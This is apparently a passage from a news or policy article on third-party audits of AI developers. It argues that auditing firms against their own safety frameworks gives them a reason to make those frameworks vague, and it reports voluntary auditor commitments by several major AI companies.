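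The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own safety framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the developer's jailbreak tests or compare them with anyone else's. Because developers are audited against their own frameworks, they have a reason to keep them vague. An auditor could have checked xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions against the company's records, but would have much more trouble finding a violation of the "overall judgment" that replaced it.

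Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had made a voluntary federal commitment to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027. The reported terms don't include a duty to publish the auditors' findings or to respond when an outside test contradicts a company's figures.
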